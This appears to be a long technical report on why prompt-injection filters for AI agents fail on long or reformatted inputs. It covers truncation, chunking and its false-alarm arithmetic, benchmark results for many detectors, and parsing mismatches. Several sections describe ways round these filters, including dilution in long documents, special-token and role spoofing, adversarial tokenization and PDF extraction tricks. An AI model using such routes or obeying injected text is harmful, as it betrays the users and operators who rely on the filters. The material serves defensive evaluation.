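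Two deployments can therefore use the same filter and treat an oversized file in opposite ways. Model Armor skips files larger than 4 megabytes. LiteLLM, a gateway that can call Model Armor before it forwards a request, blocks such files by default and returns an error giving the file's size and the limit. An optional setting lets attachments through unscanned only when the gateway has no data to send, as with a link to a file stored elsewhere. The setting does not cover oversized documents because LiteLLM's developers reasoned that an operator would probably want to block a real but unscanned document.

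AISIX, a gateway that works with Microsoft's service, avoids truncation. According to *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, it sends at most 10,000 characters per call, splits longer text and has every piece checked. By default, it also blocks a request if Microsoft's service fails or times out.

Other integrations are designed to keep the application running when screening fails. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* notes that Google's model platform, Vertex, can continue without screening if Model Armor is unavailable or has certain internal errors, so a normal answer from the model does not prove that any check took place. Promptfoo recommends that developers log skipped and failed checks separately from clean results. This is good advice for oversized texts too, because without such a log an operator can't find out how much of what the agent read was never checked.

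### The same choice in firewalls and antivirus programs

Older security products have had size limits for decades, and their settings offer much the same choices. A web application firewall, for instance, inspects requests before a website processes them. The body of a request, which carries form entries and uploaded files, can be very large, and the firewall has to hold it in memory while searching it.

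| Program | What it inspects | What happens to larger input |
|---|---|---|
| AWS WAF, a web application firewall | The beginning of a request body | The operator chooses: judge the part inspected, count the request as a match, or count it as no match |
| ModSecurity, an open-source web application firewall | Request bodies up to a set size | The operator chooses: reject the request, or inspect the part that fits and pass the rest |
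| Suricata, a network monitor | The data in a connection up to a set depth | It stops reassembling the data for inspection |
| ClamAV, an antivirus program | Files up to a set size | It skips the file, and raises an alert only if the operator has enabled one |

An operator can easily misconfigure how AWS WAF handles oversized requests, because the effect of a setting depends on the rule. Counting an oversized request as a match blocks it under a rule that blocks matches, but lets it in under a rule that admits trusted requests. The operator therefore has to consider the size limit separately for every rule.

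The ModSecurity firewall normally rejects a request body that exceeds the size limit. Rejecting requests interferes with the website, so an operator who only wants to observe traffic can't use that setting. ModSecurity therefore also has a setting that inspects part of the body and lets the rest through unread. According to its manual, this is not ideal because the unread part can contain an attack, but it is acceptable in some circumstances.

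A Suricata operator can raise or remove the limit, but this uses more memory and processing time. ClamAV's default addresses a different problem, since users would soon get annoyed and switch off an antivirus program that raised an alarm about every large video or disk image.

Rejecting oversized requests works well for a website because most legitimate requests are small. A login form or a comment is a few kilobytes at most, and ModSecurity has a separate limit for request bodies that excludes uploaded files. An operator can set this limit well above ordinary use, and any request that exceeds it is suspicious. An agent has no such gap between normal and abnormal lengths because much of its ordinary input is long.

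A larger window lets the filter inspect more text and also makes it practical to block texts that still don't fit. If a filter with Google's limit of 65,536 tokens blocked everything longer, the agent would lose only an occasional book or very large data file. With a limit of 512, the same policy would make the agent useless for much of its work, and the developer will be tempted to let long texts through after a partial check.

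Even with a generous limit, blocking lets anyone who can add text to a shared document push it over the limit and so keep the agent from reading it. The deployment could ask a person to decide, as some do when a filter finds something suspicious. But an oversized text may contain nothing suspicious, and reading the 12,000-token example carefully would take half an hour or more.

If the agent receives only the inspected part of a document, it reads no unchecked text and still has something to work with. This suits tasks that need only the opening, such as sorting emails by subject. For a contract, it can be worse than blocking the document, because the agent may summarize the first few pages as if they were the whole agreement, and the user has no reason to suspect that the termination clause was missing. The software should at least include a notice that the text was cut, so that the model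 can mention this in its answer.

A developer can estimate these drawbacks before choosing a policy by recording the lengths of the agent's ordinary tool outputs for a few weeks. If one output in a thousand exceeds the window, blocking will rarely disturb anyone. If one in three does, no rule for handling the excess will work well, and the developer needs a longer window or a way to inspect the text in pieces.

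## Chunking: what is lost when a long input is judged in pieces

A filter with a short inspection window can still examine a whole document through chunking, also known as segmentation. Software splits the text into pieces that fit the window, the classifier scores each piece separately, and an aggregation rule turns the scores into one verdict.

Splitting a long input into pieces lets the classifier read every passage at least once. But it never reads two distant passages together, although the protected model does, and each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

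### From pieces to one verdict

For the 12,000-token document in the truncation example and a 512-token window, the software cuts 23 full pieces and one short one. The classifier returns 24 scores, and the usual aggregation rule takes the highest. With pieces *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and a threshold *t*, the filter flags the document if

max(*s*(*x*₁), …, *s*(*x*ₙ)) ≥ *t*

This amounts to flagging the document whenever any one piece reaches the threshold. Liu used this rule when following Meta's advice to scan long texts in segments with Prompt Guard 2.

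Averaging the scores would work badly because the longer the document, the less a single bad piece moves the average. If one piece scores 0.99 and the other 23 score 0.01 each, the average is about 0.05, which looks harmless. The highest score stays at 0.99 however much harmless text surrounds that piece.

### Overlap and stride

A cut can split an instruction between two pieces, and each half may look harmless on its own. Many filters therefore let neighbouring pieces share some text. F5's *Prompt Guard* documents one such filter, an experimental component of the company's gateway for AI applications. F5 advises against using the filter in production.

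The operator can choose a piece size between 32 and 512 tokens, and the default is 512. By default, each piece overlaps the next by half its length, or 256 tokens. The stride, the distance from the start of one piece to the start of the next, is then also 256 tokens, so the pieces cover tokens 1–512, 257–768, 513–1,024 and so on. Sheltron, one of the detectors in Liu's evaluation, uses pieces of 1,024 tokens with a stride of 768, which also gives an overlap of 256.

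Any passage no longer than the overlap appears whole in at least one piece, because if a cut splits it, the neighbouring piece contains all of it. Without overlap, a cut can split even a two-word phrase.

Overlap makes the filter do more work. With a stride of 256, the 12,000-token document yields 46 pieces instead of 24, and the classifier reads about 23,500 tokens. F5 warns that too much overlap repeats work, perhaps without improving the classifier's predictions, while too little can make it miss cues near the cuts. F5 advises operators to measure the effect on their own hardware with representative data.

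### What the highest score assumes

Taking the highest score assumes that if a document contains an injection, at least one piece shows enough evidence by itself to reach the threshold. This is usually true of a blunt demand in a single sentence, because the sentence looks as suspicious in a 512-token piece as in the whole document, and often more so.

According to F5's documentation, overlap ensures that the next piece will capture an injection at the edge of the previous one. A short passage will be complete in one of the two pieces, but overlap can't guarantee that the classifier will detect it there.

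The meaning of a passage often depends on text elsewhere. A contract may define "Business Day" on its first page and set a deadline of five Business Days on its ninth. Someone who reads only the ninth page can't work out the deadline, and more overlap between neighbouring pages wouldn't help. The protected model has both pages in its context window and can combine them, but a filter that scores each page separately and keeps only the highest score loses the information about how the pages relate.

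*Prompt Overflow* found that guard models which caught injections in short inputs missed them in specially prepared over-long ones.

Missing context can also cause false alarms. A company's security handbook might introduce an example of a fraudulent email at the bottom of one page and print the email on the next. Someone who reads both pages knows the email is an example, but if the input is cut between them, the classifier receives what appears to be a real attempt at fraud. Overlapping the chunks helps if the introduction is close to the email, but not if it is in a chapter heading several pages earlier.

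### Why not simply use longer pieces?

Longer pieces require fewer cuts, so more related text stays together. But a classifier that can accept a long text doesn't necessarily judge it well. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) found this for guard models that look for harmful content. These models do a different job from injection filters, but both have trouble with a short suspicious passage in a long text.

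The researchers placed short harmful and harmless samples in neutral text from Wikipedia and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. Across 15 guard configurations, the share of harmful samples detected fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. Performance on harmless samples changed by only about one point on average, so most of the additional errors were missed harmful samples.

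Dilution, the shrinking share of the text that is harmful, lowered detection much more than length alone did. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues ran a control experiment in which they repeated the harmful sample until it filled the whole input, instead of adding Wikipedia text. Detection fell from 85 to 68 percent with repetition and from 76 to 25 percent with Wikipedia text.

Chunking reverses the dilution because a harmful sample makes up more of a short piece than of a long document. Splitting the longest inputs into 256-word pieces with no overlap raised the average F1 score of six guards from 40 to 78. F1, here on a scale of 0 to 100, combines the share of harmful texts a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the shortest inputs, scores were slightly lower with every piece size than without chunking.

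Chunking also helped some guards more than others. Chen and colleagues developed a version that reads the whole text first and, if it finds nothing, splits the text into pieces whose size depends on its length. Across five test sets, this raised one guard's average score by 40 points and left another's essentially unchanged. On the longest inputs, this method processed nearly three times as many tokens as a single reading.

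Developers therefore face a tradeoff when choosing a piece size, because large pieces can hide a short injection among harmless text, while small ones can separate passages that are suspicious only together. Smaller pieces also mean that the filter has to judge more of them correctly.

### The false-alarm arithmetic

With the highest-score rule, false alarms add up over the pieces of a document just as they do over the tool calls of a task. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, the chance of flagging a harmless document of *N* pieces is

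1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

At a false-positive rate of 1 percent per piece, a document split into 24 pieces has a 21 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁴) of setting off a false alarm. If the pieces overlap by half, there are 46 of them and the chance rises to 37 percent (1 − 0.99⁴⁶). The table applies the formula to some of the windows and strides that detectors use, again for a 12,000-token document.

| Window, in tokens | Stride | Pieces | Harmless documents flagged at 1% per piece | Rate per piece needed for 1% per document |
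|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2,048 (no overlap) | 6 | 6% | 0.17% |
| 1,024 | 768 | 16 | 15% | 0.06% |
| 512 | 512 (no overlap) | 24 | 21% | 0.04% |
| 512 | 256 | 46 | 37% | 0.02% |

To keep false alarms to a share α of harmless documents, the developer has to set the false-alarm rate per piece to 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*N*). For *N* = 24 pieces and a target of 1 percent, this is about 0.04 percent, or one false alarm in roughly 2,400 harmless pieces.

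Confirming such a low rate takes a lot of data. Even if a filter raised no false alarms in a test, the developer would need to have tested about 7,200 independent harmless pieces to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was no higher than 0.04 percent. A few hundred texts are too few to distinguish a filter that meets this target from one that will flag a fifth of the agent's long documents.

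The figure of 21 percent assumes that the classifier's errors on different pieces are independent, and it is close to the worst case for 24 pieces. If no harmless document contained more than one false alarm, the classifier would flag 24 percent of harmless documents. If its errors always occurred together, so that it flagged either every piece of a harmless document or none, it would flag only 1 percent. Real documents fall between these extremes, since a page that confuses the classifier often has similar pages around it.

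For a task that requires five such documents, 120 pieces in total, the chance of at least one false alarm is 70 percent under the same assumptions.

A developer could require two suspicious pieces before flagging a document. If a harmless document has 24 pieces, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, this reduces the chance of flagging the document from 21 to about 2 percent. But a short injection usually occupies only one piece, or parts of two when the pieces overlap, so the filter would miss many of the injections that chunking was meant to find.

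Another way to limit the damage is to withhold only the chunk that the filter flagged, which is possible because each chunk has its own score. The agent then loses 300 to 400 words instead of the whole document, although, as with truncation, a missing clause can still mislead the user.

### How well the formula predicts real false alarms

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, measured the effect directly while testing DeFuse, their detector for injected instructions that take effect later in a conversation. DeFuse scores 15-word pieces with a stride of five and takes the highest score. Like Chen and colleagues, the researchers chose short pieces because harmless material dilutes the signal in a long text. The classifier is simple enough to process a 2,000-word document in about 10 milliseconds on a laptop, so the number of pieces is not a computational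 problem.

They scored 500 harmless email excerpts at each of seven lengths, with the threshold fixed at 0.5. The last column below shows what the formula predicts if the classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of pieces, a rate chosen here to fit the measurements.

| Words in the excerpt | Pieces | Harmless excerpts flagged | Formula at 2% per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6% | 4% |
| 50 | 8 | 17% | 15% |
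| 100 | 18 | 31% | 30% |
| 250 | 48 | 58% | 62% |
| 500 | 98 | 86% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98% | 98% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% |

The fit is surprisingly good given that each word appears in up to three overlapping pieces, so the errors can't be fully independent. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in fifty harmless pieces flagged all the 2,000-word excerpts.

Yet DeFuse had barely become worse at telling harmless and injected documents apart. In random pairs of one harmless and one injected document of the same length, the injected one scored higher in effectively every case for 20-word excerpts and 99.8 percent of the time for 2,000-word excerpts. The scores of harmless documents had risen with length because the highest of 398 scores tends to be higher than the highest of two, but the threshold had not changed.

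Szczepaniak and colleagues recommend thresholds that take length into account. They set a threshold to flag about 5 percent of harmless corporate emails, which typically had 200 words, and applied it unchanged to other collections. It flagged 46 percent of Wikipedia articles and 84 percent of government reports, which typically had 6,690 words. When they cut every document to 100 words and set the threshold for that length, it flagged between 4 and 9 percent of each of the five collections.

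They attribute the difference to the number of pieces. The cropped texts support this, but content may have mattered too. Web pages were typically about as long as the emails, at 212 words, and the filter flagged 18 percent of the pages. A minority of very long pages could explain some of that gap.

With a threshold that depends on length, an injection must score higher in a long document than in a short one to be flagged. How many more injections the filter misses as a result depends on how clearly the classifier separates them from harmless text. In the length experiment, DeFuse could have used a threshold that flagged none of the harmless excerpts and still caught at least 95 percent of the injected ones at every length, but those injections came from the same generator as its training data.

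The researchers also tested DeFuse on injections built from wording absent from the training data, in documents of about 100 words. It caught 88 percent of them at a false-positive rate of about 5 percent. At the threshold that produced no false positives, it caught only 35 percent on average, or 56 percent with a different set of phrasings, and both figures varied widely between repetitions.

False alarms grew more slowly in the harmful-content tests of Chen and colleagues. With 512-word pieces, the average false-positive rate rose from 14 percent for a single piece to 35 percent for 64 pieces. If errors had been independent and equally likely in every piece, the guards would have flagged practically every document. But the researchers had removed any Wikipedia passage that one of several guards flagged as unsafe, so most pieces contained text unusually unlikely to set off an alarm. False-alarm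 rates would probably have grown faster with unscreened documents. Even with the screened text, cutting the longest inputs into 512 pieces of 64 words raised the rate to 75 percent.

### Nine detectors on long documents

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, tested nine detectors on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. (The lead author is Yupei Liu; Zhuowen Liu wrote the evaluation of fifteen detectors.) The benchmark covers four tasks in which a language model reads something that an outsider has written and makes a recommendation or drafts a response:

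- reviewing a scientific paper and giving it a rating
- deciding whether a job applicant's résumé meets the requirements
- reviewing a proposed change to a program and deciding whether to approve it
- summarizing an email thread and drafting a reply

Each task has a synthetic and a real dataset. GPT-5 wrote 100 synthetic documents for each task, building the long ones section by section to keep them coherent. The real datasets consist of rejected submissions to a machine learning conference, résumés from a careers website, code changes from GitHub and corporate emails released during the Enron investigation.

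The detectors include small classifiers, methods that use a full language model, and PIShield, an activation probe. The researchers tested all nine against the same type of handwritten injection. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the four tasks.

| Detector | False positives, synthetic | False negatives, synthetic | False positives, real | False negatives, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
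| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% | 17–53% | 0–50% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% | 63–100% | 0–7% |
| DeBERTa-based detector | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| DistilBERT-based detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0–3% |
| Embedding-vector detector | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% | 0% | 18–74% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% | 0–2% | 33–100% |
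| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% | 46–100% | 0% |

Four of the nine detectors were useless on these documents. The DeBERTa-based and embedding-vector detectors flagged nothing, known-answer detection flagged everything, and the DistilBERT-based detector flagged all but a few emails.

The other detectors distinguished some injected documents from harmless ones. PIShield had the best result on the synthetic code reviews, where it raised no false alarms and missed 13 percent of the injections, but it missed 85 percent on the synthetic emails. Attention Tracker caught every injected résumé in both datasets but flagged about a third of the harmless ones. None of the nine detectors had low rates of both errors on all four tasks.

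With 100 synthetic documents per task, the results are uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences may be due to chance. The main pattern is much larger and also appears in the real documents.

The table gives each detector's errors at one threshold. A detector with many false alarms and few misses may have the wrong threshold for long documents, as DeFuse did. This may also be true of Prompt Guard 2, which flagged all the injected synthetic résumés and 41 percent of the harmless ones. A higher threshold might have removed some of those false alarms without missing many injections, but checking this would require the detector's scores as well as its verdicts.

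### Changing the size of the pieces

Liu and colleagues also tested splitting inputs into segments, because a detector might perform poorly on a long input processed whole. They counted a document as malicious if the detector flagged any segment, and repeated the test with different segment sizes.

Smaller pieces reduced misses but substantially increased false alarms, and larger pieces generally had the opposite effect. No detector balanced the two well at any size, and the researchers concluded that segmentation alone does not make existing detectors robust on long documents.

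Both halves of this result fit the earlier evidence on dilution and accumulating false alarms. At a fixed threshold, changing the piece size usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The test doesn't rule out better results from adjusting the threshold to the number of pieces, the remedy Szczepaniak and colleagues propose.

### Long documents also weaken defences inside the model

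The difficulty extends beyond filters. Liu and colleagues tested defences that try to stop a model from following an injection. One was MetaSecAlign 8B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to ignore instructions in the data it reads. Attacks against it succeeded at most 1 percent of the time on three established benchmarks with shorter texts, but an average of 78 percent of the time on *LongPIBench*.

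Benchmarks differ in many ways besides length, so the researchers also ran a more controlled test on the paper-review task. They kept the paper, the attack, the model and its standing instructions the same, and gave the model either the abstract, the abstract and two randomly chosen sections, or the full paper. They changed the task only to ask for a judgment based on the supplied text.

| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
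|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

The percentages are attack success rates. PromptLocate works outside the model and tries to find and remove the injected passage after a detector has flagged a document. Both defences worked much better on the abstract than on the full paper. Without a defence, the attack nearly always succeeded at every length, so longer inputs could hardly make the model itself more vulnerable.

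Oddly, the figures in the full-paper row are identical to the benchmark's averages over all four tasks, while the separate results for paper review are 56 percent for PromptLocate and 100 percent for MetaSecAlign 8B. If the paper-review results are the right comparison, the decline with length was even steeper.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline. Extra harmless text may dilute whatever signal a defence relies on, or it may change the relative positions of the trusted and injected instructions in a way that favours the attack. Their experiment shows that adding text weakens the defences, but not which explanation is right.

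A filter and a specially trained model may therefore both become weaker on the same documents. Using both still makes sense, but their failures may not be independent. Multiplying the two failure rates measured on short texts would then greatly overestimate the combined protection.

### Why did Prompt Guard 2 do so much worse here?

Prompt Guard 2 had false-positive rates of 41 to 95 percent on the synthetic documents, but Liu found that both versions flagged under 1 percent of harmless short tool outputs. Piecewise scoring could explain part of the difference, because a short tool output fits into one piece, while a scientific paper may need several dozen.

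*LongPIBench* does not explicitly state how each detector handled over-long inputs in the main test. But Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly all the injections, which suggests it examined much more than the first 512 tokens of each document.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much piecewise scoring could contribute to false alarms. In Liu's tests on passages of ordinary prose, the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 had a false-positive rate of 0.3 percent, and the larger version had 0.1 percent. At 0.3 percent per piece, the detector would flag 7 percent of harmless 24-piece documents and 26 percent of harmless 100-piece documents. To flag 95 percent of harmless 24-piece documents, it would have to flag about 12 percent of harmless pieces.

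So the number of pieces is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The tools in the other test returned short database records, while this test used résumés, code and scientific papers, some of which may resemble an injection to the classifier. A code review, for instance, contains many requests to change things.

Differences in setup probably mattered as well. The original Prompt Guard flagged 32 percent of the short harmless outputs from AgentDojo in Liu's evaluation, but at most 4 percent of the long harmless documents in *LongPIBench*. Scoring a document in more pieces can't lower its highest score, so something else must explain the lower rate. The two evaluations may have turned the model's output into a verdict differently. The original Prompt Guard gives separate probabilities for injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts to override a model's safety training, and Liu added the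 two. A test that used only one would produce fewer alarms.

A developer can separate these effects by running the filter on harmless documents that the agent handles and recording the score of every piece. If the filter rarely flags individual pieces but often flags whole documents, the threshold needs to account for length. If it flags a large share of the pieces, the classifier is unsuited to that kind of text, and changing the aggregation rule won't fix it.

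## Parsing: the same content in different forms

Even a filter that examines a whole document can examine different text from what the protected model receives. Before an agent receives a web page or a spreadsheet, software extracts the words, formats them and divides them into tokens. The filter may get its copy at a different point in this process or through different software. A parsing mismatch occurs when two programs derive different content or structure from the same input, as when network monitors and hosts reassembled the same packets differently.

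### Telling a mismatch from other failures

Suppose a filter passes a document containing an injection, and the agent follows the injection. If the filter never examined that part of the document, the cause is truncation. If it did, the developer can rerun the filter on the exact text the protected model received. If the filter now flags the text, it originally examined a different version, and the cause is a parsing mismatch. If it passes the text again, the cause is misclassification.

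Misclassification is common even when the filter has the right text. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors on instructions embedded in documents and found that the detectors scored instructions near zero if they weren't harmful in themselves. Prompt Guard 2's scores depended on how harmful the wording was and hardly at all on whether someone had planted the instruction in a document.

The causes need different remedies. A longer window doesn't correct a parsing mismatch, and a better classifier may not help if the conversion has removed the evidence from the copy it receives.

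The examples below show where two readings can part. None of them involves an attack.

| Stage | Input | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A spreadsheet total displayed in thousands | $1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Serialization | A two-line address | Two lines | One line with a backslash and an "n" in the middle |
| Character encoding | The letter é | One character | An e followed by an accent |
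| Tokenization | The word "tokenization" | token + ization | token + iza + tion |
| Chat template | A tutorial that quotes a speaker marker | Ordinary text | The start of a new message |
| Images and text | A café's opening hours, posted as a picture | The hours | The name of an image file |
| Several steps | The day of a meeting in one email, the time in another | Two incomplete messages | An appointment |

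### Extraction from pages and files

A PDF file contains commands that draw characters at given positions on a page. Software that extracts the text processes the file separately from software that displays the page, and *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that the PDF standard doesn't require the extracted text to match the displayed text. This separation helps make documents searchable and accessible, but it also means that extractors can put the same text in different orders. Given a price list with items on the left and prices on the right, one extractor may output each item followed by its price, while another outputs all the items and then all the prices.

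Liu and Ming tested 16 PDF processing programs and seven commercial services. The text a model received depended mainly on the software that prepared the file, so the same model could receive different text from the same PDF depending on whether it was uploaded through the API or the web chat. A developer who uses a hosted model may therefore not know which version of the text the model receives, and so which version the filter has to check.

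Office files have similar problems. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested ten widely used extractors. In Li's spreadsheet example, shown in the table, the cell stores 1,000,000, but its number format makes Excel display $1,000. Six of the seven extractors that handle spreadsheets returned the stored number, and the seventh returned the displayed one. On a slide with four text boxes, five extractors produced three different reading orders.

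Many ordinary files contain content that some extractors miss or that viewers never see. In a sample of documents from government sources, 7 percent of spreadsheets displayed a value materially different from the stored one, and 56 percent of Word documents had footers, which some extractors drop. Speaker notes, which many extractors include although the audience never sees them, were in 71 percent of presentations. A filter that treated these features as suspicious would flag most of the presentations.

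An injection filter should read the same text as the model it protects, even if that text is a poor rendering of the page. A developer can ensure this at the extraction stage by extracting the text once and giving the result to both. This isn't possible if a screening service extracts text from the original file itself and the model's provider does the same with different software.

Even when the filter and the model read the same extracted text, that text can differ from what a person sees on the page. Li tested eight commercial assistants and coding agents with files whose extracted text differed from the displayed page, and each one adopted the misleading version in at least one of five scenarios. The files contained no instructions to the model, so an injection filter would have had nothing to detect.

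Extraction also discards evidence. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that most defences work on text after extraction has removed the PDF's structure. Fonts, annotations and inconsistencies between extractors might have shown why a passage was suspicious, but a filter that receives only the words can't use them.

### Serialization and character encoding

Tools usually hold their results as records with named fields, such as the title, time and place of an event. To pass a record to a model, software serializes it, which means writing it out as text in a format such as JSON or YAML. JSON represents a line break inside a field as a backslash followed by the letter n, while YAML can spread the field over several lines. The model can usually interpret either format. A filter that searches for an exact phrase will miss it if a line break or extra indentation falls in the middle, and a classifier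 trained on ordinary prose may react to the brackets and field names themselves.

Mismatches can also occur within a single letter. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, can represent é as one character or as an e followed by a combining accent. The Unicode Consortium calls such sequences canonically equivalent, meaning they represent the same abstract character and should always look the same. A program that compares the numbers will treat them as different, so a search for "café" can fail on a page where a person can see the word.

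*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both the raw text and a normalized version, and raising an alert if normalization removed invisible control characters. It also advises developers to test whether the filter's tokenizer handles Unicode the same way as the model's.

### Tokens and the markers that show who is speaking

A tokenizer normally splits a given text in only one way. According to *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025), the tokenizer for Meta's Llama 3 models splits "tokenization" into "token" and "ization", although "token", "iza" and "tion" would also be valid. A filter and a model from different families may therefore receive the same text as different tokens.

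This rarely matters for ordinary text, since each program gets the kind of split it was trained on. But *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports that a model's safety training can fail to carry over to an unusual split of the same text. An outsider who writes an email can't normally choose the split. Still, the result shows that a model can understand text in a form where its refusal training no longer works, and there is no obvious reason a classifier would be immune.

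This case is hard to classify as either a mismatch or a misclassification. The filter had the right characters, but its tokenizer may have split them into tokens that were of little use to the classifier. The developer's check, which reruns the filter on the model's text, wouldn't reveal this because the filter would split the text the same way again.

Defenders can also use tokenization. Disguised text tends to break into many short tokens because its character sequences were rare in the tokenizer's training data. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes measuring the average number of characters per token and blocking text when that average is too low, which takes almost no computation. A developer would have to check for false alarms on legitimate material that also splits into short tokens, such as long codes or text in less common languages.

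Once the text is in tokens, the model has to keep track of who wrote what. Chat models use a template, a set of formatting rules that puts markers around each message to show whether it comes from the developer, the user, the assistant or a tool. Most templates use reserved tokens as markers. If a marker's characters appear in ordinary text, software should encode them as ordinary tokens.

Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays an explanation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and shows a popular software library encoding the same short string in two ways. The default setting produces one reserved token, and another setting produces six ordinary ones. If the filter's software produces the ordinary tokens and the model's produces the reserved one, the filter treats the string as quoted text, while the model processes it as the start of a new message.

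Blocking every such string can also block legitimate work. In a forum thread titled *Disallowed special token found*, a user described how a coding assistant refused to work with a collection of files for learning about language models because the lessons contained speaker markers. A forum member replied that the refusal was a deliberate guard against prompt injection.

Correct encoding doesn't solve the whole problem, because models don't identify the speaker by reserved tokens alone. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that they also use the style of a message and any layout that resembles the template. Every model tested could mistake text from a tool for a message from the user. Two programs can therefore process the same tokens but attribute them to different speakers.

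A filter that receives only the tool output lacks some of the cues that the model uses. Giving it the conversation in its own template helps only partly, because model families mark the same roles with entirely different token sequences, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents.

### Web pages as text and as pictures

Some agents read a web page's HTML, while others receive a simplified text version or a screenshot. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of pages, each with an injected page and a clean copy, to test how much the form affects detection. They converted every page into four forms: HTML; Markdown, a lightly formatted plain text; an accessibility tree, the outline of a page that screen readers use; and a full-page screenshot. A model then checked that the injection was present in all four, so that if a detector missed it in one form,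 the cause would not be that the conversion had removed it.

Three general-purpose models acted as detectors for every form of the content. The first figure in each cell is the share of injected pages they caught, derived from the published accuracy and false-positive rates. The second is the share of clean pages they flagged.

| Model | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
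| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% / 46% | 88% / 33% | 90% / 26% | 83% / 28% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 95% / 48% | 72% / 29% | 90% / 39% | 25% / 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% / 67% | 94% / 69% | 98% / 71% | 64% / 34% |

GPT-5.4 nano caught nearly all the injected pages when they were presented as HTML, but only a quarter as screenshots. Small, inexpensive models like this one raised many false alarms, and the results of stronger models varied less between forms. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among the prompted models in all three text forms, with nearly the same score in each. But a filter has to be cheap, so the results for small models are more relevant.

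Different forms also exposed different attacks. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, caught 74 percent of the injected pages in its best text form, and 88 percent when an alarm in any of the three text forms counted as a detection. Using all three forms would require reading every page three times, and false alarms would add up across the readings as they do across the pieces of a long document.

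The opening hours of the café in the earlier table exist only in the picture, so a text filter can't assess them unless another program first recognizes the words in the image.

### Content that the agent assembles

An agent can read the day of a meeting in one email and the time in another, then enter the appointment in a calendar. A filter that screens each tool output separately never checks the two together. Splitting a long document between two related passages causes a similar problem, but overlapping the pieces can't solve it here because the passages come from different sources and may be many steps apart. The survey *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that guard models become less effective when an attacker spreads instructions over several turns of a conversation.

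A guard model could instead read the record of the whole task, but the record must be in a form the model can accept. *RePolicy* (2026) compares guard models on the same agent transcripts, but the form of the input varies between models. WildGuard received up to 2,048 tokens of user content and 29,000 tokens of the agent's actions and their results. Llama Guard 4 received the full transcript but has a context window of only 8,192 tokens. The smaller Qwen3Guard model received the agent's steps in the slot meant for an assistant's reply, while the larger one received the transcript as a single message to moderate. Differences in the models' verdicts may therefore reflect the input format as well as the models themselves.

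Filters that check an agent's actions can have the same parsing problem as filters that check the text it reads. The security company Adversa AI surveyed 11 open-source agents and found that 10 had command filters that read commands differently from the shell, the program that runs them, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

### Testing detectors on what agents receive

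Most published scores for injection detectors come from tests on collections of prompts, emails and documents, but a detector in an agent screens serialized records, short confirmations and lists. To find out whether the published scores predict how a detector will behave in an agent, Liu tested fifteen detectors and the two general-purpose judges on text taken from agents' tools.

AgentDojo includes the sequence of tool calls that solves each of its tasks. Liu ran these calls in the simulated environment without a language model and recorded 339 outputs in the exact format an agent would receive. These outputs are certain to be harmless because no attack had been planted. Liu then placed the benchmark's standard attacks in the environment, ran the same calls again, and counted any output that differed from the clean run as injected.

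Liu had first tried the more obvious method of searching each output for the words of the attack. AgentDojo writes its outputs in YAML, which wrapped the longer attack texts onto new lines. As a result, the search missed every output that carried one particular attack and labelled them all harmless. Because of this parsing mismatch in Liu's own label checker, correct alarms on these outputs would have counted as false alarms.

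The procedure also covered τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline and whose tools return JSON. τ-bench supplied 1,533 harmless outputs and 584 injected ones. Liu added BIPIA, an injection benchmark made of emails, tables and programming questions, for comparison with the usual kind of test. The table shows eight of the detectors and both judges. The last three columns give the share of injections caught when the threshold allows false alarms on 1 percent of harmless texts.

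| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 1% | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Wolf Defender | 1% | 0% | 74% | 91% | 4% |
| Prismor | 7% | 46% | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1% | 0% | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0% | 0% | 61% | 61% | 32% |
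| Sheltron | 11% | 4% | 20% | 95% | 57% |
| PIGuard | 29% | 11% | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30% | 67% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | 4% | 57% | 54% | 15% |
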